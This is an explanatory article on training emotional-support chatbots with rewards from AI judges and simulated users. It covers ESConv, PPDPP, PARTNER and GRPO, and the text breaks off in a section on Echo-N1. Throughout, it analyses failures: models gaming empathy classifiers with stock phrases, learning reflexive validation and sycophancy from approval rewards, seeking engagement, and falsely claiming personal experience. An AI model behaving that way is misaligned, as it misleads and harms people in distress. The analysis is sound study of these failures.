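# Reinforcement learning for emotional support with rewards from AI judges and simulated users

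## How a supportive chatbot is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning for emotional support trains conversational AI systems to help people in distress. Developers have a language model hold practice conversations, give each conversation or reply a score, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Research groups have worked on this since about 2021, and since 2025 they have applied it to the kind of large language models behind general-purpose chatbots. The score may come from an AI model that grades empathy, a language model playing the person in distress, real users, or clinicians. It is an open question which behaviour these scores end up rewarding. A model can score well by helping, but it may also be able to do so by agreeing with whatever the person believes or by keeping the person talking.

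### A task without an answer key

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the task. A person arrives with a negative emotion, its intensity (rated from 1 to 5, say) and an underlying problem. The helper knows none of these at the start, and has to find out over several turns what is wrong, comfort the person, and suggest something they can do about it. The support counts as effective if the intensity is lower at the end. In the paper's example conversation, it fell from 5 to 2. Empathy is only one part of support under this definition, because comfort alone may leave the person no better off.

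Suppose a woman writes, "My sister forgot my birthday again. She has never cared about me. I'm going to tell her not to come to my wedding." A good helper might ask what happened last year, spend some time on the hurt, or carefully raise the wedding. Nobody can list all the right replies. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EIBench* that emotional tasks often have no single correct response, and that what matters is how the other person's state changes over the conversation.

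### Imitation and reinforcement

The older way to train a supportive chatbot is imitation, called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations between people, cut each one off just before a supporter's turn, and adjust the model to make the recorded reply more probable. The model misses skills that the recordings lack. Liu and colleagues, who recorded crowdworkers, left out a helping skill known as "challenging", which means pointing out discrepancies or irrational beliefs, because they judged it too difficult for people without professional experience. A model trained on those conversations therefore sees few examples of how to disagree with someone who is upset. The model also never sees how a seeker would react to its own replies, because the recorded seeker was answering the recorded supporter.

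In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a person or an automated grader scores them, so nobody has to supply an ideal reply. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, suggests that training on a model's current output helps. It compared fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the original model with fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later.

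In the same experiments, reinforcement learning improved the answer that the model gave most often, but not the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. It seemed to make good answers more frequent without adding new ability. These results come from one mathematics model, so they are weak evidence about emotional support. If the pattern carries over, training mostly selects among ways of replying that the model already has, and the choice of score determines which ones become more frequent.

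### One step of training

Engineers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next replies based on the conversation so far. A training step begins when the software picks a scenario from a stored set, such as the one about the woman and her sister. It gives a second language model the woman's persona, her situation and often a hidden wish, something she wants from the conversation but won't say outright. She might want help making peace, or she might want someone to agree that her sister is selfish.

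The policy and this simulated user then exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation or they reach a turn limit. The finished conversation is called a rollout. It receives a score, called the reward, which could be the simulated user's own report of how it feels at the end. The software compares this reward with an expected value and changes the policy's internal weights, making the words it used more probable if the conversation scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. The cycle then repeats with a new scenario.

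The policy receives no explanation of its reward. If a conversation went well because of a kind second reply and despite a clumsy fourth one, a single final reward makes both kinds of reply more likely. Zhu and colleagues criticize the standard method for this, and some developers add a turn reward, which scores each reply separately.

### PPO and GRPO

The advantage is the reward minus the expected reward. Most of the cases below use one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

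*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given point. A reply that leads to more reward than the estimate has a positive advantage. PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of rollouts. It compares the new probability of each piece of text with the old one. Once the ratio leaves a set band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving further in the direction the advantage favours no longer improves the training objective. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With the band at 0.8 to 1.2, it averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

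*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which does without the second network. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the very end. GRPO runs the same scenario several times and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four conversations score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, so their distances from it are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The squares of those distances average 0.05, and the square root of that is about 0.224. Dividing each distance by 0.224 gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, notes that this convention affects the estimate.) Training pushes the policy away from the two lower-scoring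 conversations and towards the two higher-scoring ones, and the push is strongest for those that scored 0.2 and 0.8.

GRPO compares a conversation only with the others in its group, so the one that scored 0.4 might have been decent, and it would have ranked first in a weaker group. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, four conversations that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce exactly the same four advantages as the group above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the scores vary little. In mathematics, a small spread at least comes from counting right and wrong answers. When a language model grades empathy, a gap of 0.01 may be noise, and GRPO would give it as much weight as a real difference.

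Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model trained long enough on an imperfect score tends to exploit the score's flaws.

### Where the score comes from

A judge is a language model or trained classifier that scores a reply or a whole conversation, usually with a rubric. It has no access to the support seeker, so it may have to guess how they would react. In *PERM* (2026), for example, one of the judge's scores is a five-point rating of how positively the seeker would probably receive the reply.

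A simulated user has a persona and a hidden wish, which a judge often can't see. It also responds to each message, so a tactless reply affects the rest of the conversation. But its score doesn't measure a real person's feelings, and it can't reflect what happens after the conversation, such as whether a wedding went ahead or two sisters ever spoke again.

Of the sources of reward, only real users know first-hand how a reply felt, but the developer receives only a thumbs-up, a rating, or the fact that the person kept writing. Users can't compare a reply with alternatives they never saw, and they usually rate it before they know how the advice worked out. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, describes a predictable problem with this feedback. When approval labels reward affirmation, models learn to conflate support with endorsement, because endorsement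 does well in the short term.

Clinicians may give a low grade to a reply that the user liked, because they know signs of risk that a user may miss and can grade against professional standards. But they work from a transcript, so they cannot see the person's face or know what happened the following week.

None of these training setups includes the sister's account, so the policy could be rewarded for writing that she has never cared without anyone checking whether that is true.

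### What "verifiable" means when the verifier reports a feeling

The phrase "verifiable reward" comes from work on mathematics and code. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, introduced it for rewards computed by a fixed program. The program extracts the final number from the model's solution and compares it with an answer known in advance, giving 10 points for a match and 0 for anything else. A different checker should reach the same result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage is that no learned reward model is needed, so the policy has no flawed grader to exploit, though it can still find answers that pass the check without being correct.

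Real checkers make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them with two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones, and derives corrections from those rates. These error rates make sense only because each answer is in fact right or wrong.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, borrow the phrase for an emotion score from 0 to 100 that a simulated user reports. They call the score "verifiable" and "deterministic" because the simulator derives each change by reasoning from its persona, its goals and the dialogue so far. A researcher can confirm that the simulator reported 63, read its stated reasons, and see whether it reports a similar score on a second run. These steps check consistency, but there is no independent score to compare with the 63, so researchers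 cannot calculate an error rate of the kind that Cai and colleagues use.

Researchers can still check whether the scores agree on average with human ratings or psychological questionnaires, and Wang and colleagues cite correlations of this sort. This check is worth doing, but it is much weaker than having an answer key. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a companion model on scores from a learned judge, classifies its task as one of the "non-verifiable problems", which seems the more accurate label.

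### Three replies to one message

In the example of the woman and her sister, one possible reply is "That must hurt, especially when it isn't the first time." This acknowledges a feeling and is true whatever the sister did or meant. Another is "You're right, she has never cared about you," which endorses a claim about the sister's feelings based on a forgotten birthday. A third is "Good for you. Tell her not to come." This endorses an action that affects at least two people.

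All three can sound equally warm, so they are hard to grade. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) makes this point about endorsement phrased in validating language, and therefore measures soothing, reframing and agreement with the user's reading of events separately. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) goes a little further and argues that surface behaviour is an unreliable guide, because the same words can be good communication in one context and uncritical agreement in another. If the sister really has been cruel for years, for example, endorsing the user's view is justified.

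*Lost in Delusion* (2026) provides some empirical support for this distinction in a harder setting. It analysed conversations in which users voiced delusional beliefs and matched conversations in which they were only distressed. Repeatedly accepting the user's premises distinguished the dangerous kind of empathy. Long runs of emotional validation were also associated with fewer safety interventions in both kinds of conversation, with a correlation of about −0.33. So a model that only acknowledges feelings may still fail someone who needs to hear something else.

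### Names for the failures

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without doing what the developers meant the reward to measure. In programming, this means code that passes the tests but does not work. In emotional support, it might be a reply filled with phrases that a judge associates with empathy. Because the term depends on what the developers intended, a flattering model has not hacked its reward if the company wanted approval and trained for it. The fault is then in the company's choice of target. Training can go too far even when an exact checker gives the reward. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, the model's average score on a wider set of tests typically fell as training moved it further from its starting point.

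Sycophancy is commonly defined as excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model echoes a user's claim but gives a different answer when asked neutrally. This test works for facts the model demonstrably knows, but it is not much use for questions such as whether a user's sister cares about her. Broader schemes try to cover such cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorts sycophancy by what the model endorses, with separate categories for factual claims, moral framings of social situations, users' beliefs about themselves, and their plans and work. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats sycophancy as a matter of degree, on the view that validation is harmless in itself and becomes a problem only in excess.

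Reflexive validation means affirming a person's account or actions whether or not they merit it, and it is the narrower failure that matters most for supportive chatbots. To detect it, one has to change the story so that the user is plainly in the wrong and check whether the chatbot still affirms them, because a single reply is not enough evidence. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that training against simulated users shifted a policy's judgements of who was at fault in personal conflicts. The effect depended on a simulator that gave higher rewards to the replies that validation-seekers prefer, and the experiments did not involve real users.

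Engagement-seeking is behaviour that prolongs or multiplies conversations without regard to the user's benefit, such as ending every message with a question or making the person feel guilty about leaving. It comes from a different incentive than reflexive validation does. An emotion score taken at the end of one conversation doesn't reward the chatbot for a return visit the next day, whereas a reward that counts messages or returning users encourages longer or more frequent conversations, and would count a lonely person who writes all night as a success.

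## Learning which support strategy to use: the ESConv planners

Much of the earlier work with rewards focused on choosing the next supportive move, such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or making a suggestion, which is a smaller decision than how to word a whole reply. Researchers call these moves support strategies. Their labels mostly come from ESConv, the dataset of conversations that Liu and colleagues published with their definition of the task. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of supportive dialogue systems, counted 330 citations of ESConv by June 2025.

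### How Liu and colleagues collected ESConv

Crowdworkers served as both supporters and seekers. Would-be supporters first worked through a tutorial with a quiz question on each strategy, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Seekers filled in a survey about their problem, their main emotion and its intensity on a scale of 1 to 5. In about three quarters of the conversations, the seeker was going through the problem at the time.

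Before writing a message, the supporter had to pick one of eight strategies. Questions made up 20.9% of the choices, affirmation and reassurance 16.1%, suggestions 15.6%, and a catch-all category that included greetings and thanks 18.1%. Self-disclosure, reflection of feelings, information and restatement were rarer. Supporters mostly asked questions early and made suggestions later, while reassurance stayed fairly constant.

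Seekers rated the supporter's helpfulness during the chat and their own distress after it. Average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14, and Liu and colleagues take this as showing that the support worked. But they kept only 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations they collected, and one criterion for keeping a conversation was that distress fell by at least one point. A conversation could miss that criterion if it met the others, but the researchers rechecked 130 such conversations, concluded that most of the seekers had read the scale backwards, and revised 92% of the conversations. They also had no comparison group of people who waited or who chatted with an untrained stranger. ESConv is a reasonable collection of conversations that went well, but it can't show how much of the relief came from the strategies.

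### SUPPORTER and the reward for positive replies

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, objected that training models to copy recorded replies and strategies doesn't explicitly aim to improve the seeker's mood. Their system, SUPPORTER, uses reinforcement learning to learn how to choose among internal components called experts, rather than among ESConv's eight labels. The experts have learned to predict the seeker's emotions or the keywords that would fit the conversation. The chosen expert produces a short hint, which the model adds to the conversation before picking another expert. After two rounds, the model writes the reply.

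The reward has four parts. One compares the positivity of the reply, as scored by an emotion classifier, with that of each message the seeker has sent so far. At turn T it is

reward = sum over t = 1 to T of cos(π/2 × t/10) × (positivity of reply − positivity of seeker's message t)

Zhou and colleagues wanted empathy early in the conversation and encouragement later, so they weighted the reply's positivity by a sum that gains a term with every turn. The weight is 0.99 in the first turn, 4.35 in the fifth and 5.85 in the tenth. Another part of the reward favours replies about as positive as the seeker's next message. The remaining two parts reward coherence with what came before and with what comes next, to stop the model from encouraging someone who is still explaining what went wrong.

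None of this measures how the seeker would react to the model's own reply, because the seeker's "next message" comes from the recorded conversation. The emotion classifier was only 66% accurate, and positivity is easy to produce. In the example of the woman whose sister forgot her birthday, "That must hurt" would probably score below "You'll have a wonderful wedding!"

The positivity measure can give high scores to stock phrases. SUPPORTER scored highest at 0.743, and an older empathy model called MoEL came second with 0.658. Zhou and colleagues found that MoEL often repeated lines such as "I am glad I could help you", which the classifier rates as very positive. When they removed the emotional rewards from SUPPORTER, its score dropped to 0.664, so the rewards did raise measured positivity. Crowdworkers who chatted with the systems also preferred SUPPORTER to a model that predicts ESConv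 strategies, by 56.5% to 30.4%, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from stock phrases. Zhou and colleagues say that a reward model trained on human feedback would be better.

### PPDPP and the "problem solved" reward

The next system, from *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), returned to the eight labels and replaced the recorded seeker with a simulated one. It uses four models. A small language model, the planner, reads the conversation and picks a strategy. The software turns the strategy's label into an instruction, for example to ask the patient to elaborate, and ChatGPT, as the therapist, writes one short sentence that follows it. A second copy of ChatGPT, given a description of an emotional problem, answers as the patient, and a third judges how the patient is doing. Only the planner is trained.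 It is the policy, and its only action is to choose one of the eight labels.

After each exchange the judge answers the question of whether the patient's issue has been solved. It must choose one of four verdicts, which the software converts into numbers:

| Verdict | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | −1 |
| The patient feels the same | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better | 0.5 |
| The patient's issue has been solved | 1 |

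The software queries the judge ten times, because its answers vary, and averages the values. If the average exceeds 0.5, the conversation ends as a success and the average becomes the reward. Otherwise, the planner receives a fixed reward of −0.1 for the turn and the conversation continues. If the conversation has not succeeded after eight turns, it ends as a failure and the last average becomes the reward.

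An invented conversation with the woman from the earlier example shows how the planner works. The planner first picks a question, and ChatGPT asks what happened last year. The woman replies that her sister forgot then too. Next the planner picks reflection of feelings, and ChatGPT writes that being forgotten twice must hurt. She agrees. The planner then picks a suggestion, and ChatGPT proposes telling her sister how it felt before deciding about the wedding. The woman says she will call her sister tonight.

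| Turn | Strategy | Ten verdicts | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | 1 worse, 6 same, 3 better | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Reflection of feelings | 2 same, 8 better | 0.30 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Providing suggestions | 6 better, 4 solved | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The algorithm credits each choice with the total reward from its own turn onwards. Ignoring a very slight discount, the total is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.5 for the question, 0.6 for the reflection and 0.7 for the suggestion. The algorithm is simpler than PPO or GRPO and subtracts no expected reward, so any positive total makes a choice more likely. The update therefore makes all three strategies more probable in similar situations and gives the suggestion the most weight. The second turn moved the average from −0.25 to 0.30, but its reward doesn't reflect that improvement, because every turn that leaves the conversation unfinished receives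 the same −0.1.

Deng and colleagues tested the planner on 130 ESConv situations, using simulated patients. ChatGPT succeeded in 100 of them (76.92%) without a planner, and in 95 with a planner trained only to imitate the human supporters' choices. Adding reinforcement learning raised that to 110 (84.62%). With a planner trained on the reward alone, without imitation, ChatGPT succeeded in 109.

The planner therefore succeeded in ten more conversations than plain ChatGPT, but the same judge supplied the reward and counted the successes. Three human annotators also mostly preferred the planner's replies to those of other systems.

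### A search tree over strategies

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, tackle the problem of crediting individual choices by trying alternatives. From a given point in a conversation, their system (AFlow) tries different strategies, has one language model write the supporter's reply and another answer as the seeker, and builds a tree of possible continuations. A third model grades each reply from 0 to 5 on empathy, information, naturalness and strategic effect. The reward is

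reward = (0.1 × empathy + 0.1 × information + 0.1 × naturalness + 0.2 × strategy) / 2.5

A reply with grades of 4, 3, 4 and 3 gets 1.7 / 2.5 = 0.68. The system estimates a strategy's value by looking up to three turns ahead and averaging the rewards it finds there. It then passes this estimate back up the tree so that earlier choices also get a value.

The "flow" in the name refers to the rule that turns these values into a policy. Each point in the tree has a flow, which is the search's estimate of its value multiplied by a second, learned estimate. The flow into a point must equal the total flow out of it through the possible next moves. If a point has a flow of 0.8 and three strategies lead to points with flows of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the policy satisfies the rule by picking them with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Training penalizes departures from the rule over every stretch of every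 searched conversation, which is how a late outcome influences an early choice. The policy keeps using the second-best strategy fairly often, whereas a method that only maximizes reward would tend to drop it. A further training term compares pairs of strategies tried at the same point and pushes the learned estimate for the better one above the estimate for the worse one.

Zou and colleagues report that on ESConv, AFlow picks the same strategy as the human supporter 65.10% of the time, compared with 58.41% for GPT-4o, 61.22% for Claude 3.5 and 62.00% for a baseline with several cooperating agents. On macro-F1, which gives rare strategies the same weight as common ones, AFlow scores 63.58 and the multi-agent baseline 60.46. AFlow's reward came from a model's grades, so agreement with human supporters is at least a different measure from the one used in training. But it only measures whether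 the strategy labels match, and a seeker might have done equally well with another strategy.

### Several strategies in one turn

Human supporters often combine strategies in a single turn. In ESConv, 17.7% of supporter turns contain two or more, such as a reassurance followed by a question. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to do the same. Their All-in-One version writes all the strategies and their pieces of the reply in a single pass. The One-by-One version writes one strategy and its piece of the reply, then decides whether to add another, up to a maximum of three.

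Both versions first imitated ESConv. The researchers then had them write out their reasoning about the seeker's situation, beliefs and emotions before replying, using examples from four larger models. GRPO training came last. Its reward is the similarity between the strategies the model chose and the ones in the recording:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed to match the recording) / (length of the longer sequence)

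If the human reflected a feeling and then asked a question, but the model only reflected the feeling, the model's response is one edit away from the human's two-step sequence, so the reward is 0.5. The One-by-One version adds a point for correctly stopping or continuing. Badly formatted output gets no reward. This is still imitation, carried out by reinforcement learning, because the reward doesn't involve a simulated seeker.

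The simulated seeker appears only in the test, which follows PPDPP's scheme with GPT-5 as both seeker and judge and a limit of ten turns. A baseline that uses one strategy per turn succeeded in 13.85% of 130 conversations, or 18. The other results were:

| Training stage | All-in-One | One-by-One |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 17.69% (23) | 16.15% (21) |
| With written reasoning | 32.31% (42) | 26.15% (34) |
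| With reasoning and reinforcement learning | 34.62% (45) | 40.00% (52) |

For All-in-One, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 32.31% to 34.62%, a gain of three successful conversations that could easily be chance. Written reasoning had already added 19. For One-by-One, reinforcement learning added 18, which is much more convincing. However, three annotators who ranked complete dialogues put All-in-One first overall, ahead of the version with the higher simulated success rate.

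### Is good support a matter of picking the right label?

In the best direct test with people, Liu and colleagues had participants chat with two versions of the same small model. One predicted a strategy from the conversation before replying, while the other drew strategies at random, with the same overall frequencies as in ESConv. Over 100 conversations, participants preferred the predicting model by 56 to 36. It did better at identifying problems and making suggestions, but its lead in comforting, 47 to 39, wasn't statistically significant. So the timing of a strategy matters, though the model that chose at random still won over a third of the comparisons.

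The One-by-One and All-in-One results also give the premise some support, though two models are limited evidence. Reinforcement learning raised One-by-One's exact agreement with the recorded strategies from 29.55% to 33.53%, and its success rate also rose. All-in-One's agreement and success rate both barely changed, with agreement going from 29.72% to 29.97%.

PPDPP found little benefit in imitating human strategy choices. A planner that did so performed slightly worse than no planner, and when the planner was also trained on the reward, the human labels added one successful conversation in 130. Strategies that work for crowdworkers may not suit ChatGPT, which can reassure and make a suggestion in one sentence without being told to. Or ChatGPT, when it plays the patient, may respond to different things than people do. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

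It is also hard to say how well any model picks the "right" label, because two papers evidently measure different things under similar names. Zou and colleagues report 58.41% agreement on ESConv for GPT-4o without special training. Zhu, Dou and colleagues report 0.67% for GPT-5, under a stricter rule that requires the whole sequence to match. That rule can't explain all of the gap, because even on turns with a single recorded strategy, the best model trained in the second paper agreed with the human only 38.24% of the time.

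The more basic problem is that the same strategy label can cover very different replies. Liu and colleagues define affirmation and reassurance as affirming the seeker's strengths, motivation and capabilities. In one of their example conversations, a seeker whose friend drinks too much wonders about cutting off contact for a while. The trained model picks affirmation and replies, "I think it's a great idea!" This reply endorses a plan after only a few sentences about the friend, yet it has the same label as praise for the seeker's patience would. PPDPP's instruction for this strategy is to provide affirmation and reassurance "on the situation they just described", which is even closer to endorsing the person's account. A reward for picking affirmation at the right moment would be the same for both kinds of reply. Self-disclosure has a different problem, because a claim that a crowdworker could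 reasonably make is false when a chatbot makes it. In the same conversation, the model claims to have been in the seeker's situation.

Because Liu and colleagues left out "challenging", none of PPDPP's eight instructions to ChatGPT is to question what the patient has said. ChatGPT might do this anyway while making a suggestion, but no reward could train the planner to select it, because the planner can only choose from those eight instructions.

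### What "solved" means

In PPDPP, the judge infers that the problem is solved from a short sentence by the simulated patient, such as "I'll call her tonight," rather than from an explicit statement. "Feels better" scores 0.5 and "solved" scores 1, so nine verdicts of "feels better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, which ends the conversation as a success. The paper's main text also counts an average of exactly 0.5 as a success, which ten verdicts of "feels better" would reach, but the appendix requires more than 0.5. A success rate of 84.62% therefore means that the judge usually thought the patient felt better. If the appendix describes the actual rule, each success also included at least one verdict of "solved."

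Deng and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts with human annotators' labels on a sample of 50 emotional support conversations. The two matched closely, with an F1 score of 93.4 out of 100, which is good evidence that ChatGPT judges a transcript much as a person would. But the annotators were reading about the same simulated patient, and had no better access to how a real one would feel.

Results can change greatly with a different judge and simulator. In PPDPP's test, a plain 2023 version of ChatGPT succeeded in 100 of 130 conversations. In the test by Zhu, Dou and colleagues, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model all succeeded in none. Zhu, Dou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of emotional support without special training. That seems doubtful, since GPT-5 is far stronger than the 2023 ChatGPT. The tests use different prompts, turn limits and judges, and any of these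 could explain the gap.

The measure can count a conversation as a failure even when the seeker feels better. In one example, the simulated seeker is anxious about two friends who have quarrelled. DeepSeek-R1 helps her draft a message that sets boundaries, and she reports feeling calmer. A few turns later, in the same chat, she says she has spoken to both friends and they have agreed to a call. From the fourth score on, the judge always gives 0.5, the value for "feels better", but the conversation reaches its limit and counts as a failure. Many people would call this a decent outcome, and under the rule in PPDPP's main text the conversation would have counted as a success after the fourth score.

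Zhu, Dou and colleagues tell the judge to choose "solved" if the patient has worked out how to solve the problem, but don't ask it to consider whether the solution is a good one. The woman with the forgetful sister could say, "You're right, I'll tell her not to come, and I feel so much lighter." A judge following these instructions could reasonably mark her issue as solved, and the planner would then receive the same reward for approving the plan as for helping her make peace.

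### Whether a cost per turn hurries people

PPDPP subtracts 0.1 per turn to encourage efficiency. Moving one of the ten verdicts from "better" to "solved" adds 0.05 to the final reward, so an extra turn raises the total reward only if it converts more than two verdicts. The pressure to finish early is moderate, since a conversation that succeeds in turn five with a perfect 1.0 still gives the planner's first choice a total of 0.6, more than the 0.45 from one that barely succeeds in turn two. But the software ends the conversation as soon as the average score passes the threshold, so the planner can't build on early relief to reach something more lasting.

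PPDPP's conversations move faster than the human conversations in ESConv, the dataset that supplied their scenarios. The human conversations averaged 29.8 messages and 22.6 minutes, and Liu and colleagues excluded any with fewer than 16 messages. PPDPP's averaged 4.56 turns, or about nine messages of one sentence each, so most would have been too short to include.

It is unknown whether this would make a real person feel hurried, because the patients were simulated and Deng and colleagues didn't train a planner without the penalty for comparison. Their annotators preferred PPDPP on suggestions by 52% to 12% over Ask-an-Expert, a system that consults another language model about the patient's feelings before replying, but preferred Ask-an-Expert on comforting by 27% to 14%. One would expect this pattern from a planner that moves quickly to advice, but it could equally come from Ask-an-Expert's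 focus on feelings.

The same paper has a clearer example of a reward that improves one outcome at the expense of another. Deng and colleagues also trained a planner to bargain for a buyer, with a reward based on the final price. After reinforcement learning, the planner got better prices but reached a deal in only 61.2% of negotiations, down from 66.5%.

AFlow, by contrast, assigns a value of zero to any simulated continuation in which the conversation ends prematurely, so a strategy gains nothing by cutting the seeker off. One advantage of PPDPP's penalty is that it discourages engagement-seeking.

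## Training against an empathy judge: from PARTNER to Echo-N1

A reward for picking the right strategy counts praising someone's patience and approving their plan as the same strategy. A judge that reads the whole reply can, in principle, distinguish them, and its empathy score can serve as the reward. The preceding conversation usually comes from a stored transcript, so no real or simulated user has to answer the reply. This reduces the resources needed for training, but the policy then depends entirely on the judge's reading of the text.

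### PARTNER and its empathy scale

PARTNER, an early example, is based on the small language model GPT-2 and edits replies that people have already written. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, trained it on posts from TalkLife, an online forum where people write about their mental health and other members respond. At each step, the model either chooses a place in the reply and writes a sentence to insert there or replace an existing one, or it stops.

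The judge is a classifier with an accuracy of about 80%. It rates emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations from 0 to 2 each, for a total of 0 to 6. Emotional reactions express warmth or compassion ("I'm so sorry"). Interpretations show an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences ("That must hurt, especially when it isn't the first time"). Explorations are questions about them ("How did you feel when she forgot last year?").

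Sharma and colleagues saw that a model could satisfy this scale by pasting "That must have been really hard for you" under every post. They therefore added three more terms:

reward = 1.0 × change in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × mutual information

An edit that takes a reply from 1 to 3 on the empathy scale earns 2 points. Fluency is the typical probability that GPT-2 gives each word. It was around 0.14 for PARTNER's finished replies, so the weight of 10 turns it into about 1.4 points. Coherence is another classifier's estimate of whether the new sentence fits the ones around it. Mutual information measures how well the post predicts the reply and the reply predicts the post. A stock phrase gives few clues about the post it answers, so it should score low on this measure.

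PARTNER raised the classifier's score by 1.64 on average, compared with 0.75 for a version trained only by imitation. Six graduate students in clinical psychology found PARTNER's replies more empathic and specific than those of four other models, but they preferred rewrites by people with clinical training 80 to 90% of the time.

The mutual information term was meant to prevent stock phrases, but it didn't help on Sharma and colleagues' measure of variety, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words. Variety fell from 0.424 after imitation to 0.381 after reinforcement learning, and it was 0.386 when they removed the term.

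One of PARTNER's rewritings also shows an error that this kind of judge could miss. A seeker writes about overthinking what friends say, taking criticism personally and being sick of feeling paranoid. PARTNER adds "It's hard when you're with such people" to the reply, which shifts the blame to the friends when the seeker had blamed their own reactions. The added sentence has the form of an interpretation, but it misreads the seeker in a way that would be easy to accept.

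### Learning a score from preferences

PARTNER's judge places each reply on a fixed scale. Many later systems learn a score from pairs of replies to the same message, where a person or a model has marked one reply as better. The standard loss for training such a reward model is

loss = −log σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply)

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's probability that the preferred reply is better. Suppose the model scores the preferred reply, "That must hurt", at 1.2 and the other reply, "Good for you. Tell her not to come", at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ gives 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, σ would give 0.31, the loss would be 1.17, and the correction to the scores would be more than twice as strong.

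The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. To keep scores centred on zero, some developers add a penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. The square is 2.56 for 1.2 and 0.4, but zero for 0.4 and −0.4, which have the same gap. Even with this penalty, the training labels don't show whether either reply was good, so when both are flattering, the model learns only which one the labeller preferred.

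The arithmetic would work equally well if the labeller had preferred "Good for you", so the choice of labeller matters a great deal. In *ESCRAG-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model. Starting from ESConv, they had three models reason about what was happening in each conversation, what state the client was in, and what might help. They kept stronger and weaker lines of reasoning, and GPT-4o turned these into two competing replies. GPT-5-chat rated both replies on seven measures, some from the client's point of view and others from a counsellor's or an outside judge's. They kept a pair only if one reply was at least as good as the other on every measure and better on three or more, which left 3,667 pairs.

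They trained the policy first on 500 examples from GPT-4o and then with GRPO against the reward model. The policy writes a draft, the software uses it to look up three of the preferred replies from similar conversations, and the policy then writes its final reply. A format reward adds one point if the policy writes its reasoning before the reply. Under GRPO, this point has no effect once every reply in a group receives it, because the group's average also rises by one point.

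GPT-5-chat also scored the results. For the smaller of two policies, the average score rose from 7.12 to 8.14 after imitation and to 8.35 after ordinary GRPO. The full method, with look-ups during both training and use, reached 8.50. Most of the gain therefore came from copying GPT-4o. Some of the rest may reflect GPT-5-chat's biases, since the reward model learned from preferences that GPT-5-chat had chosen. The human comparison is better evidence. In 57 of 100 conversations, annotators preferred the larger policy to GPT-4o with the same kind of look-up.

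GRPO's biggest effect was on a measure called non-lecturing empathy, which rose by 0.60. In one example, a client whose friends make hurtful jokes asks whether to keep seeing them. The policy trained without look-ups asks what boundaries the client might want to set. The full system's reply doesn't mention boundaries and offers "you're not alone in this" instead. Liu, Hu and colleagues consider this reply better because it is warmer and avoids premature advice, but neither reply answers the question, so a client who wanted an answer might not find it better.

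*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) also used synthetic preferences, and two psychotherapists annotated 200 pairs as a partial check. One of its reward models agreed with the synthetic labels on 98.1% of test pairs. Accuracy that high shows that the labels follow a pattern a model can learn, but it is little evidence of whether people in counselling would choose the same replies.

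### Two judges for an AI companion

*Echo-N1*, a paper from the company NatureSelect, describes a more elaborate reward. The researchers trained a companion model, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using two judges. The empathy judge compares the model's reply with a reference reply and returns 1 if the model's reply is better and 0 otherwise. The human-likeness judge returns 1 if the reply reads as though a person wrote it. The total reward is the sum of the two scores, except in everyday chit-chat, where only human-likeness counts.

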